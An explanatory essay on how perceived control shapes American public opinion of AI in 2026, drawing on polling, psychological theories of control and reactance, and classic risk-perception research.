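# Perceived control and the risk of public backlash against AI deployment

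## Public opinion of AI in 2026 and the question of control

Perceived control is how much influence people believe they, or people like them, have over something that affects them. Risk researchers have used the idea for decades to explain why the public tolerates some hazards and opposes others, and some commentators now use it to explain why so many people dislike artificial intelligence (AI). If they are right, giving people a say over AI might improve its reputation as much as making it safer or more useful. Most of the relevant polling comes from the United States, and it shows that Americans are using AI more even though most of them think poorly of it.

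The share of US adults who use chatbots such as ChatGPT rose from 33% in the summer of 2024 to 49% in February 2026, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. Pew Research Center (2026) found 51% in June. Between the 2024 and 2026 surveys, Pew changed its question from "have you ever used" a chatbot to "do you ever use" one. More people could say yes to the older wording, so if anything the figures understate the growth. In the March 2026 edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 51% of adults had used AI tools to research a topic, up from 37% eleven months earlier. However, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a two-wave survey from the University of Pennsylvania, found that the share of adults who had not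 used AI in the past month rose from 16% in the spring to 21% in June and July. Summer holidays may account for some of that increase.

### What the polls found

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults in late September 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. In October, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026) reported a poll with the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. In Quinnipiac's March poll,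 respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives by 55% to 34%, compared with 44% to 38% in April 2025. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, reports that the share who see more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, returning to its 2023 level.

Most of the gap between 57% and 39% comes from whether the poll offered a middle answer. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. Annenberg and Pew also offered a middle answer, and 39% and 40% of their respondents expected a negative effect on the country or on society. The Quinnipiac and ABC polls offered no middle answer, and 55% and 57% of their respondents gave a negative one. So roughly four in ten Americans hold a negative view even when they can choose a middle answer, and perhaps another sixth lean that way when they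 can't. Answers about pace vary less. In February, 63% told Pew "too quickly", and 64% told AP-NORC "too fast", though YouGov (2026) found 71% in one of its May polls.

Every year since 2021, Pew has asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The figures below, from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), are the percentages who were more concerned than excited.

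| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Concern about AI jumped between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT reached a mass public, and the overall level has hardly changed since. Within that total, some age groups have moved sharply in opposite directions. Adults under 30 were the least worried group in 2021 and are now more worried than anyone except people over 65, while concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47% in three years. The samples for each age group are small, so single-year changes mean little, but both trends hold across several surveys. Young adults have turned against AI, although they are among its keenest users, but the same can't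 be said of the public as a whole.

People in much of the rest of the world view AI more favorably than Americans do. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) note in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew compared. Stanford data cited in Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) show that 59% of respondents worldwide expected more good than harm from AI in 2025, up from 55% the year before. People in those countries mostly encounter the same kinds of products, so the technology alone probably cannot explain American hostility.

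The divide between users and non-users only partly explains why AI is both widely used and widely disliked. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of non-users expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States, compared with 29% of heavy users. But only 29% of heavy users expected a positive impact. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, an online survey from the summer of 2026, 48% of daily users described themselves as worried about AI. The Rutgers sample was not random, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but the worry clearly extends to people who use AI every day.

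### The claim about control and its rivals

*Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), an article from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, argues that people oppose AI because they feel they have lost control. It opens with Formula 1 drivers who do not feel in charge even while driving, and who complain that AI now helps decide how their engines deploy power.

Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) found that 57% of adults felt they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, 30% felt they had some, and 13% a great deal or quite a bit. The share who wanted more control was 61%, up from 55% in 2024. Responses about medicine were similar. In Pew's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), 53% said they had little or no say over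 whether a provider uses AI in their care, and 63% wanted more say.

Those questions concern control over exposure, meaning the ability to choose whether to encounter AI. The eight in ten who want government to keep AI "under human control" were asked about controllability, meaning whether anyone, including its makers, can keep the system within limits. A person can feel powerless over one and relaxed about the other. In the September edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% said they worried more about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous AI agents.

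Fear of job losses is the most obvious rival explanation. McClain and Park found that 71% of adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and Gallup's figure for the next ten years is 79%. The age pattern also fits. Between 2024 and 2026 the share expecting fewer jobs rose by 12 points among adults under 30, eight among those aged 30 to 49, five among people over 65 and three among those aged 50 to 64. Concern about AI in these groups changed by +16, +4, 0 and −9 points respectively, so the groups rank in the same order on both measures. But people mostly fear for other people's jobs. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, while 30% of employed adults worried about their own job becoming obsolete.

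Another rival explanation is that people see few benefits from AI. Annenberg asked about 13 areas of life, and medical research was the only one where more people expected a positive impact than a negative one (57% to 16%). In the ABC poll, 34% of adults saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, while 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. Yet the same respondents split 50% to 49% on whether AI is good or bad for them personally. They judge its effect on society more harshly than its effect on themselves, which fits poorly with a theory that starts from each person's own loss of control. The theory fits better if people lack a sense of collective control, the belief that citizens can steer the technology through votes, courts and public bodies.

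Distrust of companies is nearly as widespread as fear for jobs. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none at all. Gallup found that in one year the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%, while the share who saw more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%. Partisanship, the last rival explanation, looks the weakest on its own, since 63% of Democrats but also 47% of Republicans in the ABC poll called AI bad for society.

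These explanations can overlap in the same person. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry is losing his job to self-driving trucks, and who also told them, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." His case surely involves both job fear and lost control, since losing a job to a machine that one had no say in adopting is itself a loss of control. The useful test is whether a feeling of powerlessness predicts opposition to AI among people who are equally worried about work, equally distrustful of companies and of the same party.

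### How to read the evidence

The polls above cannot settle this, even when they ask about control and opinion in the same survey. In Pew's June 2025 survey, 57% felt they had little or no control and 50% were more concerned than excited. From those totals alone, the share of adults in both groups could be anywhere from 7% to 50%. The two measures also moved differently between 2024 and 2025, when the share wanting more control rose six points while concern slipped from 51% to 50%. Two years of data are too few to establish a trend, but they don't support the claim.

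A correlation, written r, uses each person's pair of answers and runs from −1 to 1. Each answer gets a score, which is the number of standard deviations (the usual measure of how spread out answers are) it lies above or below the average, and r is the mean of the products of each person's two scores. If the people who feel least control are reliably the most hostile to AI, r is strongly negative. If one answer doesn't help predict the other along a straight line, r is zero.

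Annenberg's report provides a good benchmark for how well perceived control could predict views of AI's impact. It surveyed most of the same people twice, about four months apart, and their two answers on AI's expected impact had a correlation of 0.64. A straight-line prediction from the spring answers therefore accounts for 41% (0.64 squared) of the variance in the summer answers. The rest reflects changes of mind, careless answers and the vagueness of the question. If a single question about control is equally unstable, its correlation with the impact question could not be much above 0.64, even if the underlying feelings were identical. A correlation of 0.3, at which control would predict 9% of the variance, would therefore be respectable.

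Researchers usually separate the effect of perceived control from other explanations by putting several predictors into one equation and measuring how much control adds. If age, party, job fear and trust together explain 30% of the variance and adding perceived control raises the total to 32%, control has contributed two percentage points of its own. The test is fair but strict, because those two points exclude any variance that control shares with job fear or distrust.

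Across Pew's four age groups, changes in job expectations and changes in concern about AI correlate at 0.98. This is weak evidence that job fear drives concern, because it rests on four data points and averaging over each age group removes the differences between individuals. Anything else that made young adults more negative about AI in those two years, such as the fall in trust that Gallup recorded, could explain the pattern equally well.

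A survey experiment gets around this problem. Researchers randomly assign respondents to read different texts and then ask everyone the same question. Half might read that a hospital uses AI to sort scans, and the other half the same sentence plus a line saying that patients may refuse it. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike in age, politics and everything else, so a difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce comes from the added line. Such experiments are scarce. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI, of which nearly 60% relied on surveys and 12.4% used survey experiments. The method is also limited because reading a line about control is a poor substitute for having it.

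Experimenters often report a standardised effect, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, so that studies with different scales can be compared. If a text raises support for AI by 0.3 on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, the effect is 0.2. The average reader of that text is then more supportive than about 58% of people who did not read it, compared with 50% if the text had no effect. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. These labels are conventions, and a "medium" effect between two groups of equal size explains only about 6% of the variance. A small effect can matter a good deal if the text reaches millions of voters.

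These polls do not establish what causes people's opinions of AI. The gap between Annenberg's non-users and heavy users could arise because using AI makes people more comfortable with it, because pessimists avoid it, or because something else, such as a person's job, affects both. Asking people for their reasons is of limited help, since they may give whichever reason they heard most recently.

Support in a poll also does not mean that people will act. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, but answering a poll takes little effort. The backlash that matters for regulation is collective and takes more effort, because people have to organise, turn up, sue, or vote on the issue. General opinion of AI does not reliably predict when they will. Between Annenberg's two surveys in 2026, the share expecting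 AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, a change too small to distinguish from chance, while opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%.

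## What perceived control means

The polls asked about control over exposure and about controllability, but people can also lack control in other ways. Psychologists have found that one kind of control can increase a person's sense of danger while another reduces it.

Nordgren, van der Pligt and van Harreveld (2007), in *Unpacking perceived control in risk perception*, separated control over exposure, which they call volition, from control over outcomes, the ability to affect what happens once a person faces the risk. A skier has both, since she decides whether to go down the slope and then steers. Across three studies, they found that control over outcomes made a risk seem smaller, while control over exposure made it seem larger.

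They explain the effect of choice by anticipated regret, the regret people expect to feel if things go badly. A skier who breaks her leg on a slope she picked has herself to blame, whereas a pupil hurt on a compulsory school trip can blame the school. Having a choice raised the regret people expected, which in turn raised the risk they perceived.

This result can be reconciled with the observation that people put up with risks they choose more readily than risks others impose on them, which is part of what researchers mean by dread risk. How dangerous something seems and whether it is acceptable are separate judgements. Someone can think skiing is dangerous and still defend her right to ski. If the result carries over to AI, letting people opt in to a product might make them resent it less without making it seem safer, and could even make it seem a little riskier.

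When a technology affects people who never chose to use it, collective control and the controllability of the system also matter. Beliefs about controllability differ from the other beliefs about control because they concern the machine and its makers rather than the believer's own influence.

### Five situations

The table gives one reading of what control a person has in five situations. Some of the entries are arguable.

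| Situation | Control over exposure | Control over outcomes | Collective control | Controllability of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger in a car | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| User who can close a chatbot | Yes, for that product | Partly | Weak | Partly |
| Job applicant who faces AI screening without her consent | No | Little | Partly | Yes |
| Household beside a planned data centre | No | Little | Yes, while the plan is undecided | Yes |
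| Citizen who hears that developers may not be able to contain their own systems | No | No | Uncertain | No |

A car passenger chose to get in but can't steer or brake. The driver could give her some control over the outcome by slowing down when she asks, or all of it by swapping seats. Only control over the outcome is missing, since the car responds to the driver and the public regulates driving through licences and speed limits.

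Controlling a chatbot doesn't give people control over the AI that their bank, doctor or employer uses. A chatbot user can rephrase a question, check or ignore an answer, or close the window, and the company can give her settings to influence how the chatbot behaves. The lack of similar control over other organizations' AI probably explains how chatbot use, which is mostly voluntary, can be so common while most adults feel they have little control over AI in their lives. Only the bank, the doctor and the employer can let people opt out of their own systems, and a legislature could require them to.

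In the job applicant's case, the software may work exactly as the employer wants, so controllability is not the problem. She could refuse to apply, but that gives her little choice if most employers in her field use similar software. The employer could restore control over exposure by letting applicants ask for a human reader, and some control over outcomes by allowing appeals. An applicant who doesn't know about the screening can't feel that she has lost control over it. If a law then forces employers to disclose it, her perceived control may fall when she learns of it, even though her real control has stayed the same or, if the law also lets her object, improved.

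The household can escape the data centre only by moving, and it has little influence over the resulting noise or electricity bills. But it can turn to a planning board, elected councillors and neighbours with the same complaint. Local government can restore the household's control by refusing permission or attaching conditions, and the developer can do so by negotiating. Some neighbours may also fear that AI might one day escape its makers' control, but that fear has little to do with a building that uses water and power.

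The kind of control the citizen lacks is controllability, and neither she nor her neighbours can provide it. Developers might restore it with better technical methods, if such methods exist. Governments can't make an uncontainable system containable, but they can stop companies from building it, so collective control is possible even without controllability. A system can also be controllable without being under collective control, for example if it obeys perfectly but belongs to a company that voters can't influence. Answers to a poll question about keeping AI "under human control" therefore don't show which humans respondents have in mind.

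Some researchers do keep the citizen's worry separate. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) asked people about loss of human control to AI in one group of questions, and about who is responsible for harm and how well safety testing works in others. The literature review in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) notes that Americans and Europeans report concern about the erosion of human oversight even when they see benefits in healthcare and transport. But "oversight" could mean a doctor checking a scan after the software has read it, which concerns control over outcomes, or engineers being able to switch a system off, which concerns controllability.

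### Real control, knowledge, trust and personality

Perceived control is a belief, so it can be wrong. In *The Illusion of Control*, Langer (1975) used the title phrase for cases where people expect a higher chance of success than the odds justify. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes her best-known experiment, in which she offered office workers one-dollar lottery tickets in the form of football cards. Of the participants, 27 picked their own card and 26 received one that matched someone else's pick. Just before the draw, Langer asked what they would sell their cards for. Those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96.

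The price gap may not show what Langer thought it showed. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 preregistered experiments, with methods and analysis fixed in advance, on 10,825 participants. In one of them, people could bet any part of a 50-cent bonus on the roll of a die. They bet 21 cents on average whether they chose their own number or received a random one. Choice rarely made people feel luckier unless it improved their odds. The exceptions arose because some people already believed one option was better and picked it. The researchers suggest that Langer's workers may have held on to their tickets because they expected to regret selling a card they had chosen if it then won. Nordgren and colleagues also used regret to explain why chosen risks seem larger.

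Clark and Wohl only partly accept this. Lottery players who pick family birthdays do have false beliefs about their numbers, and Clark and Wohl think choosing is one of several things that can amplify such beliefs. They also point to strong associations between illusory control and problem gambling. It now seems doubtful that choosing alone creates a false sense of control.

People can also feel in control because they have been told something false about their influence. Clark and Wohl describe a study of patients with panic disorder who breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which tends to bring on anxiety. Experimenters gave some patients a dial and told them it could lower the carbon dioxide. These patients had less severe panic symptoms and felt less anxious, although the dial did nothing. Companies could in principle calm opposition to AI in the same way, with settings that change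 very little, at least until users found out. The opposite problem, having some control without knowing it, is probably more common. For example, a legal right to a human decision doesn't increase an applicant's perceived control if the applicant has never heard of it.

Knowing how something works is also different from feeling in control of it. In one study that Clark and Wohl cite, undergraduates who learned the mathematics of gambling in a statistics course did better on the test at the end of term but gambled as before. The study measured behaviour, not feelings of control, so it supports the distinction only indirectly. Other experiments have weakened the illusion of control by instructing people to think analytically. Still, a software engineer applying for a job may understand the hiring algorithm thoroughly and have no more say over it than any other applicant, and her understanding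 may even make her more aware of how little say she has.

People who lack control over AI may not mind if they trust the company deploying it. A passenger who falls asleep on the motorway trusts the driver, but has no more control over the car than a passenger gripping the door handle. A survey that measures only perceived control could therefore misclassify people who are content to depend on the company as feeling powerless.

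Finally, perceived control of AI is narrower than locus of control, an aspect of personality that the psychologist Julian Rotter published a questionnaire to measure in 1966. People with an internal locus believe that what happens to them depends on their own actions, while people with an external locus believe that it depends on chance or on other people. Bay Path University's *Rotter and Mischel*, a textbook chapter, treats this as a general expectation that differs from person to person. UBC Sauder's *Internal-External Scale (I-E Scale)* describes the questionnaire's 29 items, each of which makes people choose between two statements, such as one that puts unhappy events partly down to bad luck and one that puts them down to people's own mistakes. A woman could score as strongly internal and still say, correctly, that she had no say over the data centre.

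Rotter's scale also counts both belief in chance and belief in other people's power as an external locus of control. For AI the two are very different. A job applicant rejected by software was not simply unlucky, because someone at the company decided to use that software. So if a survey found that people with an external locus disliked AI, it would be hard to know how to respond. An opt-out might help those who resent the company's power but not those who expect life to go badly anyway.

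### Resistance or reliance on authority

Psychologists disagree about what people do when they feel that they have lost control. Two established theories give nearly opposite answers.

Jack Brehm proposed reactance theory in 1966. *Don't Tread on Me*, a handbook chapter by Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026), describes its four steps. A person believes she has some freedom, something threatens or removes it, she feels an urge to get it back, and she acts on that urge. She may do the forbidden thing, as some underage college students did by drinking more after the drinking age rose from 18 to 21. She may also turn hostile towards whoever made the threat, or come to value the lost option more. In an early experiment by Brehm and colleagues, people rated a record as more desirable once they learned they couldn't have it as a gift.

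In Brehm's theory, people feel reactance only if they knew about the freedom and felt able to use it. If so, AI should provoke the most reactance where it replaces something people had. A customer who can no longer reach a human by phone should feel more of it than a job applicant who never knew how employers sorted applications, even if the new method treats the applicant worse. Rosenberg and colleagues note that people who fail to win a freedom back may stop feeling reactance and give up, which resembles learned helplessness.

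Compensatory control theory starts from the same loss of control and predicts that people will rely on someone stronger. *Who needs control?* (Gibbs, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes three stages. First, low personal control threatens people's belief that the world is orderly. They then strengthen that belief, often by turning to an outside power such as God or the government. Once the world seems orderly again, they regain enough sense of personal control to pursue their own goals. On this theory, a household that felt powerless about a data centre might put more trust in the authorities that approved it.

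*God and the Government* (Kay, Gaucher and colleagues, 2008) provided the original evidence. In its experiments, lowering people's sense of personal control strengthened their belief in a controlling God and their defense of their social and political system. Across 67 nations, lower personal control was associated with higher support for government control. This is only a correlation, and people in badly run countries could have good reasons both to feel powerless and to want a stronger state.

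The experiments have not held up well. Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2019), in *Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, repeated the experiment on belief in God with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States. The original had nine people in each group. Kay was one of the researchers on the new study, which found moderate to strong evidence that the effect was absent in both countries. Americans who generally felt less in control of their lives did believe more in a controlling God, but this was not true of the Dutch. The replication did not test support for government, the part of the theory that matters most for AI, so it weakens that claim only indirectly and does not refute it.

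Even if the theory is right, it doesn't always predict deference. *Compensatory control and the appeal of a structured world* (Landau, Kay and Whitson, 2015) describes people siding with outside systems that they think act on their behalf. Few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies, so they are unlikely to see those companies this way, though they might see a government this way. Gibbs and colleagues add that people with little personal control are also more likely to believe in conspiracies by powerful groups, because a hostile plan is at least more orderly than chance. A powerless person might therefore come to believe that AI companies are plotting against her, rather than rely on them. Most of this research comes from Western countries, and Gibbs and colleagues argue that losing personal control is less threatening where people think of themselves mainly as members of a group.

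People may be more likely to accept a loss when it looks final than when it might still be prevented. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, told 76 students that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. One group also read that the government would definitely introduce the limits, and another that it would do so if officials voted for them, which was likely. Compared with students who read only about the experts, those who thought the limits were certain viewed them more favourably, and those who thought they might still fail viewed them less favourably. The effects appeared among frequent drivers but not among people who rarely drove.

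A second experiment, with 258 American residents, tested a ban on using phones while driving and found the same pattern when the ban would apply in the United States but not when it would apply in India. Both experiments had only about 25 to 32 people in each group, and across all drivers in the speed-limit study the negative reaction fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013) found that people also reacted favourably to restrictions when nothing drew their attention to the restriction itself.

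If this holds for technology, opposition to a data centre should peak while the decision is still open and fade once the building is running. A town that defeats a proposed data centre would also encourage other towns, since it shows that the outcome isn't settled. Laurin and colleagues suggested something similar about the uprisings then spreading in the Middle East, where people had watched neighbouring regimes fall. By the same reasoning, companies that describe AI as inevitable may be reducing resistance, if people believe them.

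People can also try to recover control as members of a group. *Political change as group-based control* (Rodríguez-López, de Lemus and colleagues, 2022) tested this in Spain and France after the 2008 economic crisis. In the first study, 146 Spaniards read that experts thought the crisis could be controlled, read that experts thought it couldn't, or read an unrelated piece about sport. Support for the main traditional conservative party, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged 23 among those who read that the crisis was controllable, 16 among those who read about sport and 10 among those who read that it was uncontrollable. Those who read that the crisis was uncontrollable also defended the political system less than those who read that it was controllable, the reverse of what compensatory control theory predicts.

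Low control reduced support for the traditional party in four of the five studies, but the evidence has weaknesses. In the first study, the low-control group did not differ significantly from the group that read about sport, so reassurance might have contributed as much to the effect as threat, and the texts did not measurably change how much control people felt over their lives. *To change, but not to preserve!* reports that people who feel a threat to their control conform more to their group's norms when those norms favour change, but not when they favour the status quo.

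Rodríguez-López and colleagues reconcile their theory with compensatory control by proposing that people first try to regain control through their group, and turn to order and authority only when acting together looks futile. This would explain why public support for government keeping AI under human control is so hard to interpret. It could come from people who want to take on the companies through their elected representatives, or from people who feel helpless and want someone in charge. On this account, the household beside the planned data centre is the most likely of the five to fight, because it has a hearing to attend and neighbours to go with. The citizen worried about systems that nobody can contain has no obvious meeting to go to, and is more likely to leave the matter to the government or stop thinking about it.

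## Risk perception research on control

Researchers began to measure how control affects public attitudes to technology in the late 1960s, starting with control over exposure. In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr assumed that society had found, by trial and error, an acceptable balance between the benefits of technologies and the deaths they cause, so accident statistics would show how much risk people accept. He plotted each activity's death rate per hour of exposure against its benefit in dollars per person, with one line for activities he called voluntary, such as skiing, and another for involuntary ones. He concluded that people tolerate about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones. He also suggested that the tolerated risk rises with the third power of the benefit, so that people would accept eight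 times the risk from an activity twice as beneficial.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new lines to Starr's data and got very different numbers. Starr's line for involuntary risks used four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He had no benefit figure for natural hazards, so he placed that point arbitrarily. Without it, tolerated risk rises with roughly the sixth power of benefit for involuntary risks, compared with a power of 1.8 for voluntary ones. Doubling the benefit would then multiply the tolerated risk by 64 for involuntary risks and by about 3.5 for voluntary ones. The two lines also cross, so the ratio between them depends on the level of benefit at which it is measured, and Otway and Cohen thought any fixed figure speculative. Some of the points were also uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year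 per person, while Otway and Cohen got about $100 by another method.

Starr's categories are a bigger problem than his arithmetic. He counted driving as involuntary, although most drivers choose their trips and steer themselves. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, asked 75 Americans to rate how voluntarily people take on various risks, from 1 for voluntary to 7 for involuntary. Motor vehicles averaged 3.04 and commercial aviation 2.88, both on the voluntary side. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, compares sailing one's own boat with travelling on a car ferry, which Starr's scheme would treat as involuntary. The ferry passenger chose to board, but she has no control over the outcome because she can't steer. Even if people accept far more risk from sailing, Starr's data can't show whether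 that is because they chose to sail or because they control the boat.

### The psychometric paradigm

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues studied risk by questioning people instead of using accident statistics, an approach that became known as the psychometric paradigm. They recruited 76 people through the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic group, and asked some of them to judge the benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power, and others to judge the risks. Those judging risks ranked the items, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item three times as risky got 30.

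Everyone then rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine qualities, such as how new the risk was and whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers. Two of the nine concerned control. One was how voluntarily people take on the risk, which is control over exposure. The other was how far someone exposed to the risk could avoid death or serious injury "by personal skill or diligence", which is control over outcomes. No question covered collective control or whether anyone could keep the technology itself within limits.

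Neither kind of control, voluntariness or controllability, predicted how risky people thought an activity was. Fox-Glassman and Weber, who repeated the study in 2013, report that perceived risk in the original data correlated 0.08 with involuntariness and −0.04 with controllability. Only dread and the likelihood that an accident would be fatal were clearly related to perceived risk, with correlations of about 0.65.

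Control became part of the theory through the group's later studies, which covered more hazards and more qualities. The best known appears in Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), which maps 81 hazards using 18 qualities. Participants rated every hazard on every quality, giving around 50,000 ratings. The researchers averaged the ratings across participants, then calculated the correlation between each pair of qualities across the hazards to see which qualities tend to go together.

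They then used factor analysis, which finds a few underlying scores that can reproduce most of those correlations. If the hazards that people rate as uncontrollable are mostly the ones they also rate as catastrophic and fatal, a single score can summarize all three ratings. Each quality has a "loading" on each factor, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely the two are related. Each hazard's scores on the factors give its position on the map.

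Two factors explained most of the variation in how people rated hazards. Dread risk combined lack of control, involuntary exposure, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences, a gut feeling of dread and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. Unknown risk combined qualities such as being new, unobservable, slow to cause harm and poorly understood by science. Dread risk predicted public attitudes better than unknown risk did. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was, the more they wanted the risk reduced and the stricter the regulation they wanted. This is the best-known evidence that a lack of control leads people to demand regulation.

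Nuclear power scored near the extreme on almost every undesirable quality, and the public and experts disagreed sharply about its risk. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein compared three lay groups with professional risk assessors. League members and students ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 items, members of a community service club ranked it eighth, and the experts ranked it 20th. Yet all four groups gave similar ratings on the nine qualities. The experts agreed that the people exposed to nuclear power had not chosen the risk and could not control it, but still thought it less risky than most of the other items.

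Experts and lay people judged risk differently even when they agreed that people could not control a hazard. Experts' ratings closely followed the estimated number of deaths each year, while lay ratings followed it only moderately and gave more weight to the worst case. Asked how many deaths to expect in a disastrous year, almost 40% of lay people gave answers that implied more than 10,000 from nuclear power, and more than a quarter gave answers that implied at least 100,000. The official Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in any year.

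Sjöberg doubts that the experts were really experts. They were a very small group of general risk assessors who rated everything from food colouring to mountain climbing, and few people know all those subjects well. He and others later studied specialists in particular fields. Nuclear engineers rated the risks of nuclear power much lower than the public did, but rated the risk from radon, a natural radioactive gas, about the same as the public did.

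### How much of dread is about control

Control's place in the dread factor doesn't show that a lack of control causes dread. In the 2013 replication, control over outcomes had a loading of −0.88 on the dread factor, so most of the variation in control ratings was shared with the other qualities in that factor. Involuntary exposure and lack of control over outcomes had a correlation of 0.80. Few hazards are high on one and low on the other, which makes it hard to separate their effects by comparing hazards.

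In the averages that Fox-Glassman and Weber published for 30 activities, controllability and perceived risk have a correlation of only about −0.16. Without nuclear power, the correlation is almost exactly zero. Nuclear power had the lowest control rating, 2.19 out of 7, and the second-highest perceived risk. But participants also saw handguns, smoking and motorcycles as dangerous, even though they thought people had a fair amount of control over all three (4.9 to 5.0). They gave vaccinations and X-rays below-average control ratings (3.7 and 3.5) but considered them among the safest items.

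When Fox-Glassman and Weber put all nine qualities into one equation, each extra point of control over outcomes was associated with 14.7 more points of perceived risk, and each step towards involuntary exposure with 10.2 more. Nordgren and colleagues separated the two kinds of control in experiments and found the opposite for both. The experiments are better evidence on this point, because with nine overlapping predictors and only 30 activities, the sign of any one coefficient in the equation can easily flip.

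The replication also casts some doubt on the link with regulation. Participants read that an unacceptable risk called for serious action such as legislation, then said how much safer each activity would have to become to be acceptable. In 1978 people had most wanted to reduce the risks they rated highest, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.66 in the two groups. In 2013 the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, and neither was statistically significant. Participants rated handguns the riskiest, but on average thought their current level of risk was about acceptable. They wanted police work, which they rated less risky, to be around 12 times safer. The sample was small and came from an online labour market, so this is weak evidence against Slovic's finding, but it shows that people do not always most want laws against the activities they fear most.

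### Averages and individuals

Sjöberg's best-known objection is that Fischhoff's group used average ratings to calculate how much of the variance in perceived risk their factors explained. The group reported that the factors explained most of it, but according to Sjöberg, analyses of individual answers explain about 20%, not 60% or more.

A small example shows how this can happen. Four people rate each of three hazards from 0 to 8, once for lack of control and once for risk. The average rating on both scales is 2 for hazard A, 4 for hazard B and 6 for hazard C. Each person's rating is two points above or below the average on each scale, and for each hazard, one person gives each of the four possible combinations.

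| Hazard | Average lack of control | Average risk | Individual answers (lack of control, risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | (0, 0), (0, 4), (4, 0), (4, 4) |
| B | 4 | 4 | (2, 2), (2, 6), (6, 2), (6, 6) |
| C | 6 | 6 | (4, 4), (4, 8), (8, 4), (8, 8) |

The three pairs of averages lie on a straight line, so their correlation is 1. Across the 12 individual answers, the variance of each rating is 20/3, with 8/3 from differences between hazards and 4 from differences between raters. The covariance, which measures how far the two ratings rise and fall together, is 8/3, because they move together only from one hazard to the next. The correlation is 8/3 divided by 20/3, or 0.4, so lack of control explains 16% of the variance in individual risk ratings, not the 100% that a researcher would infer from the averages alone.

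Within any one hazard, the correlation is zero, so people who feel less control over hazard C are no more likely to think it risky. But suppose the same four people rated all three hazards, and each kept the same position relative to each hazard's average. The rater who answered (0, 4) for A would answer (2, 6) for B and (4, 8) for C, so her risk ratings would rise exactly in step with her ratings for lack of control. All four raters would show this perfect relationship across hazards, even though the same 12 answers show no relationship across people within any one hazard.

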